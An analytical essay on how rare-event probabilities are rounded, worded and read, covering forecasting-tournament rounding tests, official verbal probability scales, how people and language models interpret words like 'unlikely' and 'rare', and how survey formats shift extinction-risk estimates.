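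One way to handle 50% answers that may only mean "unsure" is to ask a second question. In 2008 the Health and Retirement Study asked people who gave a rise in the stock market a 50% chance whether they thought a rise and a fall were equally likely or were simply unsure. According to Gouret, researchers then excluded those who were unsure. Another method, the subject of *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002), is to keep the respondents and spread the excess 50s over other values. Both methods deal only with the 50s. In Gouret's data these made up at most 70% of the answers he identified as uninformative, and the rest were mainly other multiples of five and ten. If a person with no idea of the probability answers 10% for a risk of 1 in 10,000, neither method corrects or removes that answer, though it is a thousand times too high.

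### The argument that finer numbers are false precision

If people round because they have nothing finer to report, asking them for decimals will only produce invented digits. Intelligence analysts and military planners have long defended vague language on these grounds. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes a question from a standard textbook on intelligence about what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". It also quotes the US National Intelligence Council, which avoided numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend".

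Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. World politics is too complex for anyone to calculate probabilities from data, so the numbers rest on judgment.
2. Judgment can distinguish only a few levels of likelihood.
3. Digits that go beyond those levels are arbitrary, and removing them loses nothing.
4. Arbitrary digits do harm, because readers mistake them for rigor and analysts become overconfident.

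The conclusion is that forecasters should use words or a few broad categories.

People may be able to make fine probability judgments about world politics even though it is complex. A doctor may be unable to calculate a patient's chance of recovery and still be right more often when she says 80% than when she says 70%. The claim that people can distinguish only a few levels of probability needs evidence, and researchers can test it by rounding a large number of forecasts. If the finer digits are arbitrary, rounding should leave the forecasts' accuracy unchanged. If the forecasters are also overconfident, rounding might even improve accuracy by pulling their most extreme numbers toward the middle. Researchers would have to study readers separately to learn whether precise numbers mislead them.

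### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Friedman and colleagues tested the prediction on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. In the data, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The volunteers didn't have to use round numbers, but 74% of their forecasts were multiples of five percentage points.

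The researchers computed the Brier score of the original forecasts on each question. They then divided the probability scale into bins, moved every forecast to the midpoint of its bin and computed the score again. A two-bin scale corresponds to phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is probably true. A three-bin scale corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence, and a seven-bin scale to official lists of probability words. The researchers tested seven equal bins and also the seven unequal bins of the 2015 US guidelines. The table shows how much worse the scores became under each scheme, and the number that would replace a forecast of 1 in 10,000.

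| Scheme | 1 in 10,000 becomes | All forecasters: mean (median) loss | Superforecasters: mean (median) loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bins | 25% | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |
| 3 bins | 16.7% | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| 7 equal bins | 7.1% | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| 7 unequal bins | about 3% | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

At the end of each year, the project picked out the top 2% of participants as superforecasters. Their mean losses look very large partly because each loss is a percentage of a score that was often close to zero. If a forecaster gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen, her Brier score is 0.0004. Moving her forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, which is more than 150 times as high but still better than most people's scores. The median losses are more reliable, and they show the same pattern.

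These results show that finer numbers do carry information. Rounding to the official word lists loses less accuracy than rounding to the cruder schemes. Across all forecasters, rounding to seven well-chosen categories reduces accuracy by about 1%, which an agency might reasonably accept for reports that people find easier to write. But the best forecasters, whose estimates an agency most wants, lose the most accuracy.

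Better forecasters could distinguish more levels, but once the analysis accounted for accuracy, people with more education or greater skill with numbers could not. An hour of training in probability helped by a little over half a bin, and working in a team also helped. People who answered more questions appeared to make finer distinctions too, although Friedman and colleagues note that a longer record makes small losses easier to detect.

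The study also has limits unrelated to small numbers. The forecasters gave percentages and the researchers rounded them afterward, so nobody had to choose a phrase. The average forecast looked only 76 days ahead. Friedman and colleagues reasonably defend the artificial rounding because nobody can score a phrase without knowing which number it stands for. The rounding probably makes the word lists look better than they are, since real readers would not all convert a phrase to the midpoint of its official range.

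### Forecasts below 15%

Friedman and colleagues also measured the loss separately for each part of the scale, using seven equal bins. In the lowest bin, every forecast from 0% to 14% becomes about 7%. The figures below also include forecasts of 86% and above, because a 5% chance that something happens is a 95% chance that it doesn't. A negative number means rounding improved the score.

| Group | Brier score: mean (median) loss | Logarithmic score: mean (median) loss |
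|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 3.4% (−0.5%) | −1.1% (−7.5%) |
| Superforecasters | 85.8% (32.2%) | 70.4% (55.0%) |

Differences between superforecasters' small probabilities clearly carried information. The 70.4% is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the median beside it is. For the group as a whole, replacing every small forecast with 7% improved the typical Brier score slightly and the typical logarithmic score considerably.

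This is the tournament's best evidence for the false-precision argument, and it comes from the part of the scale that matters for rare events. It suggests that ordinary forecasters too readily gave 0% or 1% to events that happened more often than that. Their numbers may have been too extreme without being too fine. If events someone calls 1% happen 5% of the time, and events he calls 4% happen 10% of the time, his numbers are too low but still distinguish the two groups. Moving all of them to 7% would make his forecasts more accurate on average but lose that distinction, which he could keep by raising each number separately.

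Rounding forecasts to the midpoint of a bin removes the differences between them and can also shift their average, so a change in the score could come from either effect or both. As a partial check, Friedman and colleagues also rounded forecasts to the average of the forecasts in each bin, and their findings held.

### Does the choice of score matter?

Friedman and colleagues cite the logarithmic results as evidence that their findings do not depend on the Brier score, and over most of the scale they are right. Near zero, however, the whole group's mean loss of 3.4% under the Brier score becomes a 1.1% gain under the logarithmic score, so a critic can fairly say that the conclusion about ordinary people's small probabilities depends on the score.

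Friedman and colleagues replaced forecasts of exactly 0% and 100%, which made up 19% of the total, with 1% and 99% to avoid infinite penalties in the logarithmic test. The test therefore treats "impossible" and "1 in 100" as the same forecast, and cannot show whether the difference between them carried information.

The Brier score needs no such change, but errors in this region barely affect it. Reporting 1% for risks of 1 in 10,000 would worsen the superforecasters' average score of 0.093 by only about a tenth of a percent, so this test would not reveal even a strong ability to tell such risks apart.

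### When a rounding test finds no loss

Friedman and colleagues also tested how coarse bins can get before they do measurable harm. For each forecaster, they found the smallest number of equal bins at which the median loss was no longer statistically significant. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, each about 9 percentage points wide. This does not by itself show that even the best forecasters cannot distinguish 3% from 8%.

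The test result probably reflects random error in people's credences rather than a limit of 11 distinct levels of confidence, and a noisy number can still be worth reporting in full. Suppose a forecaster's numbers miss the true probability by a typical 5 percentage points in either direction. Her average squared error is 25 (in squared percentage points). Rounding to the nearest 5% adds d²/12, where d is the grid step, or about 2.1. This increases her squared error by about 8%, even though her typical error is already as large as the grid step. Her Brier score rises by only 0.0002, far too little to detect with 380 questions. Friedman and colleagues call their threshold deliberately conservative, and it is best read as a minimum.

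In small samples, chance gains from rounding can hide a loss of accuracy, so an analyst may choose a grid that is too coarse.

One proposed alternative is to add noise. The analyst converts each forecast to log-odds, shifts it up or down at random, converts it back and scores it, then repeats this many times and takes the average. She increases the noise until the score becomes noticeably worse. The less noise this takes, the more precise the forecasts are supposed to be. Working in log-odds ought to suit rare events, and the score declines without the jumps that rounding can produce. If S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the probability that corresponds to log-odds x, then the sum

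ln S(x + y) + ln S(x − y)

always falls as the shift y grows. Under the logarithmic score, balanced noise therefore makes every forecast worse on average, and more noise makes it worse still.

Unfortunately, that also limits what the test can show. For any forecast,

ln(1 − S(x)) = ln S(x) − x

and since the noise averages out to zero, the expected drop in the logarithmic score is the same whether or not the event happened. Take a forecast of 75% and shift its log-odds up or down by 1, which gives 89% or 52%. The average score falls by 0.093 if the event happens and by 0.093 if it doesn't. A forecaster who makes up his digits loses exactly as much as a skilled forecaster who happens to write down the same numbers. The size of the drop reflects how extreme the forecasts are, and the outcomes play no part in it.

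With the Brier score, the effect of noise depends on the outcome. The same noise worsens the score of the 75% forecast by 0.056 if the event happens and improves it by 0.028 if it doesn't. Noise can therefore improve bad forecasts, so a decline is no longer guaranteed. Rounding seems the better test of whether the digits mean anything, despite its jumps, because it merges forecasts that differ and shows whether the difference helped predict what happened.

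Adding noise in log-odds does not make rare-event forecasts easier to test either. Multiplying or dividing the odds by ten at random worsens the log score of a 50% forecast by 0.55 nats on average, but that of a 1-in-10,000 forecast by only 0.0004 nats.

### How far down the evidence reaches

The tournament data include 109,240 forecasts that were at most 5% or at least 95% and were made within two weeks of the question's closing date, not counting the many forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. But all of these forecasts concern the same 380 questions, and each question has only one outcome, no matter how many people forecast it.

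Even 380 questions about rare events would have been too few to tell forecasts of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0% apart. If every question had carried a true risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of even one event happening would have been only 32%. If none happened, all three forecasts would have looked right.

There is good evidence that differences among the best forecasters' probabilities below 15% carry information, at least down to a few percent. The evidence for ordinary forecasters is mixed here, and it suggests that their small probabilities are often too low. There is almost no evidence below 1%. The household surveys did not accept answers between 0% and 1%, the logarithmic test counted 0% as 1%, and differences that small could not have shown up in the Brier score.

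The false-precision argument could therefore still be right about the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 when the numbers come from judgment alone. To test judgment at that level, a researcher would need about 3,000 independent questions with a true risk of 1 in 1,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event, and about 30,000 questions if the risk were 1 in 10,000. The argument is much weaker when the numbers come from counts. An airline's accident rate, for example, comes from millions of flights, and rounding it to a whole percentage destroys information that nobody disputes.

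## What "unlikely" and "rare" mean to people and to language models

Analysts who use words instead of numbers can agree on a word without agreeing on the probability it stands for. In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a member of the board that worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official had assumed something much lower. When Kent asked the other board members, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

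Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the meanings. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but cut the list to five after deciding that their evidence did not justify such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. The lowest of the five, "almost certainly not", meant 7%, give or take about five percentage points, and only "impossibility", at 0%, ranked below it. "Unlikely" was a synonym for "probably not", and Kent told readers to take it as about one chance in four.

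This chart had no phrase for a risk of 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%. Kent's example of a remote chance was a three-legged horse winning a race. An analyst who followed the chart would have to give the horse at least a 2% chance of winning or call a win impossible.

Kent reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted writers never to add a modifier to it. Colleagues he nicknamed "poets" objected that such definitions gave language a "bogus precision". They also argued that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully a writer chose the words, and Kent admitted that they had a point. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published alongside Kent's essay, Wark found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other expressions.

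*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) combined 20 studies of 52 expressions and found that the average meaning of most expressions varied only modestly between groups such as students, physicians and science writers. Mosteller and Youtz were therefore more hopeful that standard definitions could work. The exception was "possible", a word to which Kent had given a special role, which meant distinctly different things to different people. But stable averages do not show that individuals agree. Kent's board could have produced the same average every time while its members' estimates ranged from 20% to 80%.

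Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale, so if "unlikely" means 18%, "very unlikely" means 9%. If each additional "very" had the same effect, a writer would need ten of them to get down to about 1 in 5,000. Even "impossible" and "never" averaged 1%, fifty times that risk, though most people may well have answered 0%, with a few answers of 50% raising the mean.

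### Three official scales

Several organizations now publish their own definitions of probability words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses seven phrases for likelihood. US intelligence agencies use seven others, set out in the directive ICD 203. The European Commission has another set for the side effects listed in medicine leaflets. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) compares that set with what patients understand.

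The table shows the lowest category of each scale. A category with no lower limit covers infinitely many factors of ten, so the count in the fourth column stops at 1 in a billion.

| Scale | Lowest label | Official range | Factors of ten covered | Label for a 1-in-5,000 risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | exceptionally unlikely | below 1% | 7 | exceptionally unlikely |
| ICD 203 | almost no chance | 1–5% | 0.7 | none, strictly |
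| European drug labels | very rare | below 0.01% | 5 | rare |

An intelligence analyst would presumably use "almost no chance" for anything below 5%, so the category would cover 7.7 factors of ten. The 1-in-5,000 risk would then have the same label as a 4% risk, which is 200 times as likely. On the IPCC scale, it has the same label as a 0.9% risk, which is 45 times as likely. The European "rare" runs from 0.01% to 0.1%, so any risk with that label is between half and five times as likely as the 1-in-5,000 risk.

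The European scale can be finer because drug makers can count side effects in large numbers of patients. But the IPCC and ICD 203 scales are equally coarse whether or not anyone has counted the cases, so an author who knew that a risk was 1 in 5,000 could not say so using only the official words.

The scales also give the same words different meanings. "Very unlikely" is below 10% for the IPCC and 5–20% in ICD 203, so a 15% risk is "very unlikely" in an intelligence report and only "unlikely" in a climate report. The IPCC's categories overlap. Its "unlikely" means anything below 33%, so it is technically correct for a 1-in-5,000 risk too. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that people would not naturally read a list of categories this way.

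### How readers interpret the words

Official definitions help only if readers know them. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the lowest, highest and most likely probability they thought the IPCC authors had in mind.

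Of the 65 people who saw no definitions, three gave a range for "very unlikely" that stayed within the IPCC's limit of 10%. About half gave a range entirely above it. Another 67 people could open the IPCC's table of definitions whenever they liked, but only five stayed within the limit.

The wording may have made the task harder. One of the three "very unlikely" sentences used a double negative, saying it was very unlikely that heat waves and other extremes "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who missed the "not" could easily have given a high number. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase, so the double negative was probably not the main cause.

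Budescu, Por and colleagues later surveyed 25 samples of people in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. They received almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages, according to Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. In every sample, people placed the IPCC's probability phrases closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The public's mean estimate for "very unlikely" was 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

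The mean of 41% for "very unlikely" could come from some readers misreading the phrase, rather than from the typical reader taking it to mean nearly even odds. If half the readers answered 10% and the other half missed the "un-" and answered 72%, the mean would also be 41%. Kucharski, who collected ratings of 19 phrases in an online quiz, removed answers very far from a phrase's average in case people had read "highly unlikely" as "highly likely".

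People give much lower numbers when they see the phrases on their own. In the University of Illinois's *Perception of Probability Words*, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 10% for "highly unlikely" and from 1% to 5% for "almost no chance". These answers fit the official scales fairly well but are still far too high for a 1-in-5,000 risk. About three-quarters of the respondents took "almost no chance" to mean at least 1%, which is fifty times that risk.

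Wintle and colleagues tested ICD 203 on 924 members of the public, using sentences from real intelligence reports. They measured how much the range each reader gave for a phrase overlapped with the official range. For example, a reader's 1–15% and an official 5–20% share 10 percentage points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53%. With no definitions, the average overlap was 32%. A link to the table of definitions raised it to 39%, and fewer than half the people who had the link used it. Printing the official range in brackets after each phrase raised the overlap to 66%.

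When people saw the phrases on their own, without sentences, the numbers they gave for "almost no chance" were above the official range. Their numbers for "unlikely" averaged 22%, near the bottom of its official range of 20–45%. So readers inflate the most extreme negative phrases, the ones a writer would use for a rare event, rather than all of them.

A number added to a verbal probability is only as precise as the scale it comes from. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that for eight years added numbers to its probability phrases, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first but got used to it. Because the scale ran in tenths, the nearest number for a 1-in-5,000 risk would have been 0/10.

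Another proposal is to redefine the phrases to match how readers already understand them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived ranges from people's own use of the phrases. "Very unlikely" became 0–15% instead of below 10%. Budescu reports that when researchers tested the new definitions on Australian and British readers, about 40% of the readers' estimates fell within them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's definitions.

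Raising the upper limit of "very unlikely" from 10% to 15% improves agreement about ordinary risks, but it makes the phrase even less informative about a risk of 1 in 5,000. Agreement improves because readers' interpretations are more likely to fall within a wider category, and every interpretation would fall within a phrase defined as 0–100%. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for the extremes, such as 0–1%, though they warn that people may struggle to tell more than seven categories apart.

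### "Rare" on a drug label

The European labels have separate words for small risks, but patients seldom understand them as intended. Andreadis and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of how the public interprets such words in health information. "Rare" officially means 0.01–0.1%, but across seven of the studies the average interpretation was 10%, and individual answers ranged from 0% to 80%. "Common", which officially means 1–10%, was interpreted as 59% on average.

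Describing the event as severe or mild made a modest difference. "Rare" averaged 10% for severe events and 14% for mild ones, with wide margins of error.

As with the 41% for "very unlikely", a minority of very high answers may have raised these averages. But those answers probably don't fully explain the averages, because about 70% of the 1,053 participants across two of the studies gave a number outside the official range for the word they saw. These errors were more common for words that describe rarer events.

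One study in the review gave a very different result. Women attending breast cancer clinics chose from a list of probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and 58% of them chose 1 in 10,000 for "rare", which is the lower edge of the official range. The list may have helped them express a small probability, or it may only have prevented larger answers such as 10%. It also had no option below 1 in 10,000, which was the most common choice for "very rare" too.

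In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues examined for format preferences, most people wanted numbers, either alone or with words. Yet the usual argument for using words is that patients find numbers difficult.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and assume an unlikely event will not happen. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for European food safety assessors, describes research by Teigen and colleagues in which people most often associated "unlikely" and "improbable" with outcomes that never occur. For example, they took an "improbable" exam grade to be one that no student had received, even when the word would also fit grades that a few students had received.

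A follow-up experiment by Jenkins and colleagues used an event with a 20% chance. When the description was "unlikely", alone or followed by the number, people tended to pick outcomes at the end of the possible range or beyond it. Putting the number before the word removed this tendency.

These experiments are compatible with the others because the tasks differ. People who convert "improbable" into a percentage tend to give too high a number, while people who picture an improbable outcome tend to pick one that never happens. The same patient could therefore write down 10% for a "rare" side effect on a questionnaire (inflation) and ignore it when deciding whether to take the drug (erasure).

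### Models that turn words into numbers

Language models learned these words from human text, so we might expect them to interpret the words much as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested this by asking 19 models to convert each of its eleven expressions into a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model answered ten times per expression, and the study compared the results with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people.

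The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher numbers than people for the other expressions. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people.

Comparing pairs of opposites, such as "unlikely" and "likely", gives the size of the shift at the low end. If the two words were exact mirror images, the probabilities assigned to them would add up to 100%. People's total is below 100%, and the models' total is closer to it. Half the difference between people's total and the models' total is the average upward shift per word.

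| Pair | Total for people | Total for models | Average shift per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| impossible / certain | 98% | 99.9% | 1.0 points |
| very unlikely / very likely | 93% | 95.7% | 1.4 points |
| improbable / probable | 84% | 91.3% | 3.6 points |
| unlikely / likely | 85% | 95.7% | 5.4 points |

A shift of 1.4 percentage points is 70 times as large as a risk of 1 in 5,000, but the probability people assign to "very unlikely" was already hundreds of times too high for such a risk.

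The evidence that models inflate negative words more than positive ones is weak. The extra shift for "unlikely" and "improbable" averaged 2.1 points, at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). The median was only 0.9 points, and the difference was no longer significant when the models had to explain their answers. The study describes the pattern as suggestive. It makes a firmer claim that explanations reduce whatever gap a model has, as they did in 13 of the 19 models.

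*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* argues that the upward shift could give people false reassurance. If a model uses "unlikely" for an estimated 23% risk of side effects, a patient who takes the word to mean 18% will underestimate the risk. This is plausible when the risk is close to the word's usual meaning, but for a 1-in-5,000 side effect, "unlikely" exaggerates the risk on either reading. The comparison also depends on which human readers are chosen. The benchmark dates from 1990 and mostly reflects words judged outside a real report, and readers of climate reports have given much higher numbers.

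Context can also affect how a model interprets a phrase. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* describes earlier work by Belem and colleagues (2024), who asked models what probability a speaker meant by a given phrase. The models gave higher numbers when they judged the speaker's statement to be true than when they judged it to be false. People did this too, but much less.

A model's own beliefs can distort its summary of expert opinion about a rare event. Suppose an engineer writes that a valve failure is "unlikely" and means 5%. A model that considers such failures practically impossible might record 1%, replacing part of the engineer's judgment with its own. The models from 2024 are now old, and the newer study cannot show whether the effect has weakened because it presented the words without any statement.

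### From numbers to words

The same study also tested whether models are consistent when they convert numbers to words and back. It gave each model a whole number from 0 to 100, asked for a matching word or phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase meant. The error is the distance between the two numbers.

Some error is unavoidable if a model uses only a few numbers. With k evenly spaced values, each covers an interval 100/k points wide, and the average distance from a random point in the interval to its middle is a quarter of the width. The smallest possible average error is therefore

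100/k × 1/4 = 25/k

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, did best, with an average error of 4.5 points. Because it returned just 15 different numbers, its average error could not have been below 1.7 points. The remaining error came from inconsistent conversions or unevenly spaced numbers. Answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25 points, and four of the smaller models did worse than that.

An error of 4.5 percentage points is more than 200 times as large as a risk of 1 in 5,000 (0.02%), but the test could not include a risk that small because it used only whole percentages.

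Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how nine language models put risks into words. They simulated a statistical model's output as 100 estimates scattered around a central value, and presented it as, for example, the chance of a flood, cancer or seeing the northern lights. Each language model then had to describe the likelihood with one of the IPCC's seven phrases. The prompts did not include the official definitions.

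The study's main score measures whether a model uses phrases that express higher likelihood for higher probabilities, rather than calling a 60% risk "unlikely" and a 30% risk "likely". The score is also lower if the model never uses some of the phrases. The study calls this calibration, but the score does not compare forecasts with how often events happen. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, the next best model 0.78 and the worst 0.18. Most of the models other than GPT-5.4 were small.

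Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared the models' choices with reference values for each phrase. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, and most of the others by 24 to 41. All nine tended to overstate the likelihood, although GPT-5.4 did so by only about one point. Telling the models the central value did not improve their scores, which suggests that they have trouble choosing the phrase rather than working out the number.

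The study provides little evidence about rare events because the lowest central value it tested was 5%. The IPCC defines that as "very unlikely", so "exceptionally unlikely" was not the right phrase for any central value in the test. Yet GPT-5.4 used all seven phrases, so it must have called at least one risk centered on 5% or more "exceptionally unlikely". If a model uses its lowest phrase for a 5% risk, it has no lower phrase for a risk of 1 in 5,000.

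The scoring method rewards this. A model that followed the IPCC's definitions exactly would have needed only five of the seven phrases for the ten central values. With the study's penalty for unused phrases, its score could not have been higher than

ln 5 / ln 7 ≈ 0.83

even though every choice was correct. GPT-5.4 still ranked first when the researchers removed the penalty, so its lead over the other models is real. But the top score in this test does not show that a model uses the lowest phrases correctly.

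### A 0.02% risk turned into a word and back

Suppose 1 in 5,000 patients who take a drug suffers a serious side effect. A model writing the summary for patients follows the European guidelines and correctly calls the side effect "rare". A patient who understands the word as the average participant in the health studies did would think the risk is 10%, and would expect 500 cases among 5,000 patients instead of one.

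The error of a factor of 500 has two parts. The official category reaches up to 0.1%, five times the true risk, and the patient's number is a hundred times higher than that:

10% / 0.02% = (0.1% / 0.02%) × (10% / 0.1%) = 5 × 100

A patient who knew the official definition would overestimate the risk by a factor of five at most. If the model had used the IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely", even a reader who knew the definition could overestimate it by a factor of 50, because that category reaches up to 1%. The European word therefore loses less information, and most of the error comes from patients who do not know its official definition.

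The result also depends heavily on the word and on how people answer. The table applies readings from several of the studies to the same 0.02% risk.

| Word and readers | Reading | Reading divided by true risk |
|---|---|---|
| "very unlikely", climate reports, mean | 41% | 2,050 |
| "unlikely", health information, mean | 17.7% | 885 |
| "rare", health information, mean | 10% | 500 |
| "almost no chance", word alone, middle half | 1–5% | 50–250 |
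| "rare", chosen from a list, most common answer | 0.01% | 0.5 |

The rows come from different groups of people and different tasks, so they are not a fair ranking of the words. But most of the readings are at least 50 times too high. Only the women who chose from a list of small probabilities came close, and the list had no option above 1%.

The words a model would use to describe the risk are also uncertain. Neither of the two 2026 studies asked models to describe a risk between 0% and 1%, so "rare" is an assumption, and a model writing freely might use "very unlikely" instead.

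An error of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose the drug prevents a heart attack in 1 of every 100 patients, and a patient considers the side effect as bad as a heart attack. The benefit is 50 times as likely as the harm. If she reads "rare" as 10%, the harm looks ten times as likely as the benefit, and she will refuse the drug.

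## How the response scale moves estimates of rare events

The form of a question can affect both how people estimate a risk and how they interpret a word like "rare". In one survey, changing the form of the question lowered the typical estimate by a factor of 600,000.

The survey accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics estimated the chances of various disasters, including human extinction by 2100, and tried to persuade one another. The institute also asked 912 college graduates some of the questions. Most of the graduates were from the UK and the US, according to Williams, who wrote up the results with the institute.

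| Group and question | Extinction from any cause by 2100 (median) | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, asked for a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, shown examples and asked for "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's percentages fell between those of the two specialist groups. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, joked about this in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. His first thought was that the institute could have skipped the tournament and asked random people on the internet.

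The researchers then surveyed the same members of the public again, first showing them about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

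The ratio between the two risks changed little. The median estimate for AI extinction was 40% of the median for extinction from any cause in the first survey and 50% in the second. People seem to have had a fairly stable view of how the risks compared, but not of how large either one was.

### Two changes at once

The follow-up does not establish that "1 in X" produces lower estimates than percentages do, because it changed more than the format. It showed respondents a list of rare events, which the first survey did not. Respondents were also answering for the second time, and being asked again may suggest to people that their first answer was wrong.

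In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers disagreed about the cause. One thought the format mattered most, because people see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for elections. To this reader, a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low but the equivalent 1-in-1,000 chance sounds high. Another expected the list of very rare events to matter more than the format, and the survey is consistent with both explanations.

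Survey respondents entered very small percentages when they thought them appropriate. The public's median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.001%, so the 2% for 2100 was not the lowest answer the form allowed.

### Earlier surveys of the public

In 2017 Spencer Greenberg ran several online surveys about the chance of human extinction within 50 years, and the medians ranged from 1% to 0.00001%. The surveys that produced those two extremes used the same wording and had more than 200 respondents each. Respondents chose from 18 options, six of them below 1%.

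The averages of the same surveys were much steadier, between 11% and 18%. A split among the respondents could explain both results. Suppose slightly more than half choose 1% or above, nearly everyone else chooses a tiny option, and few people choose anything in between. The median is then about 1%, but it drops to a tiny option if a few people switch from the first group to the second. In a sample of 200, a share near one half has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so chance alone could cause such a drop. The average depends mostly on the people who answer 50% or more, who made up 11% to 18% of the respondents.

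If that is what happened, a small change in how many people belong to each group can shift the median by five orders of magnitude, even when the format stays the same.

In July 2018 an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, asked 395 Americans to type a percentage instead. The median estimates were 1% for extinction within 50 years, 5% within 100 years and 20% within 500 years. The box accepted decimals, but hardly anyone used them. For the 50-year question, 34% of respondents typed 0, 19% typed 1, and only 5% typed a number in between.

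These respondents' median confidence in their 50-year answer was 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, although 49 of them commented that they rarely or never thought about extinction. Someone who types 1% and claims to be certain may only be certain that extinction is very unlikely.

Some scales force respondents to overstate small probabilities. In 2013 Randle and Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in four countries using a scale whose lowest option, 1 in 100, was labeled "No chance, almost no chance". A respondent who thought extinction impossible had to choose the same option as one who thought it had a 1% chance. In that survey 24% put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more, compared with 13% of the Americans who typed their own number. The samples differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the scale.

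### Dots, decimals and "1 in X"

Isolating the effect of format requires holding everything else constant, and it helps if the question has a right answer. In *What Very Small Numbers Mean* (2002), Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson met both conditions by asking psychology students about dots on a screen.

In their first experiment, 80 students saw displays of 50,000 black and white dots, of which between 0.01% and 1% were white. The white dots were visible for two seconds, too briefly to count. Answers were decimals, such as 0.002, in half the design and took the form "1 in X" in the other half. The students saw no reference events. The table gives typical answers, calculated from the average curves for each format.

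| True share of white dots | Typical answer in decimals | Typical answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 9% | 2% |

Students overestimated small shares in both formats. The format changed their estimates by at most a factor of about four, far less than the factor of 600,000 in the extinction survey. For the smallest share, "1 in X" produced the higher estimate. This is the best evidence here on the effect of format alone, and it offers little support for the idea that using "1 in X" sharply lowers people's estimates.

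One objection is that students looking at dots have something in front of them to estimate. A person asked about extinction may have only a vague sense that it is unlikely, so the format could influence their answer more. The experiment also compared "1 in X" with decimals, and people may handle percentages differently.

A second experiment reversed the task. Students saw a number and added white dots to a black display until the share of white dots matched it. They added too many, again in both formats. If they had merely perceived white dots as more numerous than they were, they should have added too few. Cohen and colleagues infer that people are reluctant to give very small answers, whether the answer is a number or a picture.

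Two more experiments varied the total number of dots from 500 to 50,000. When 0.2% of the dots were white, the total made little difference, and the average estimate was about 5% in either format.

The last experiment left out the dots and asked 112 students to convert written numbers from one format to the other. Of the 85 whose answers could be analyzed, only 15 tried to do the arithmetic. The other 70 reused the digits they saw, turning 0.0074 into "1 in 7,400", for example, when the correct answer is about 1 in 135. This reversed the order, so that larger proportions became smaller ones. They may have learned this method from numbers like 0.01 and 0.001, where it works.

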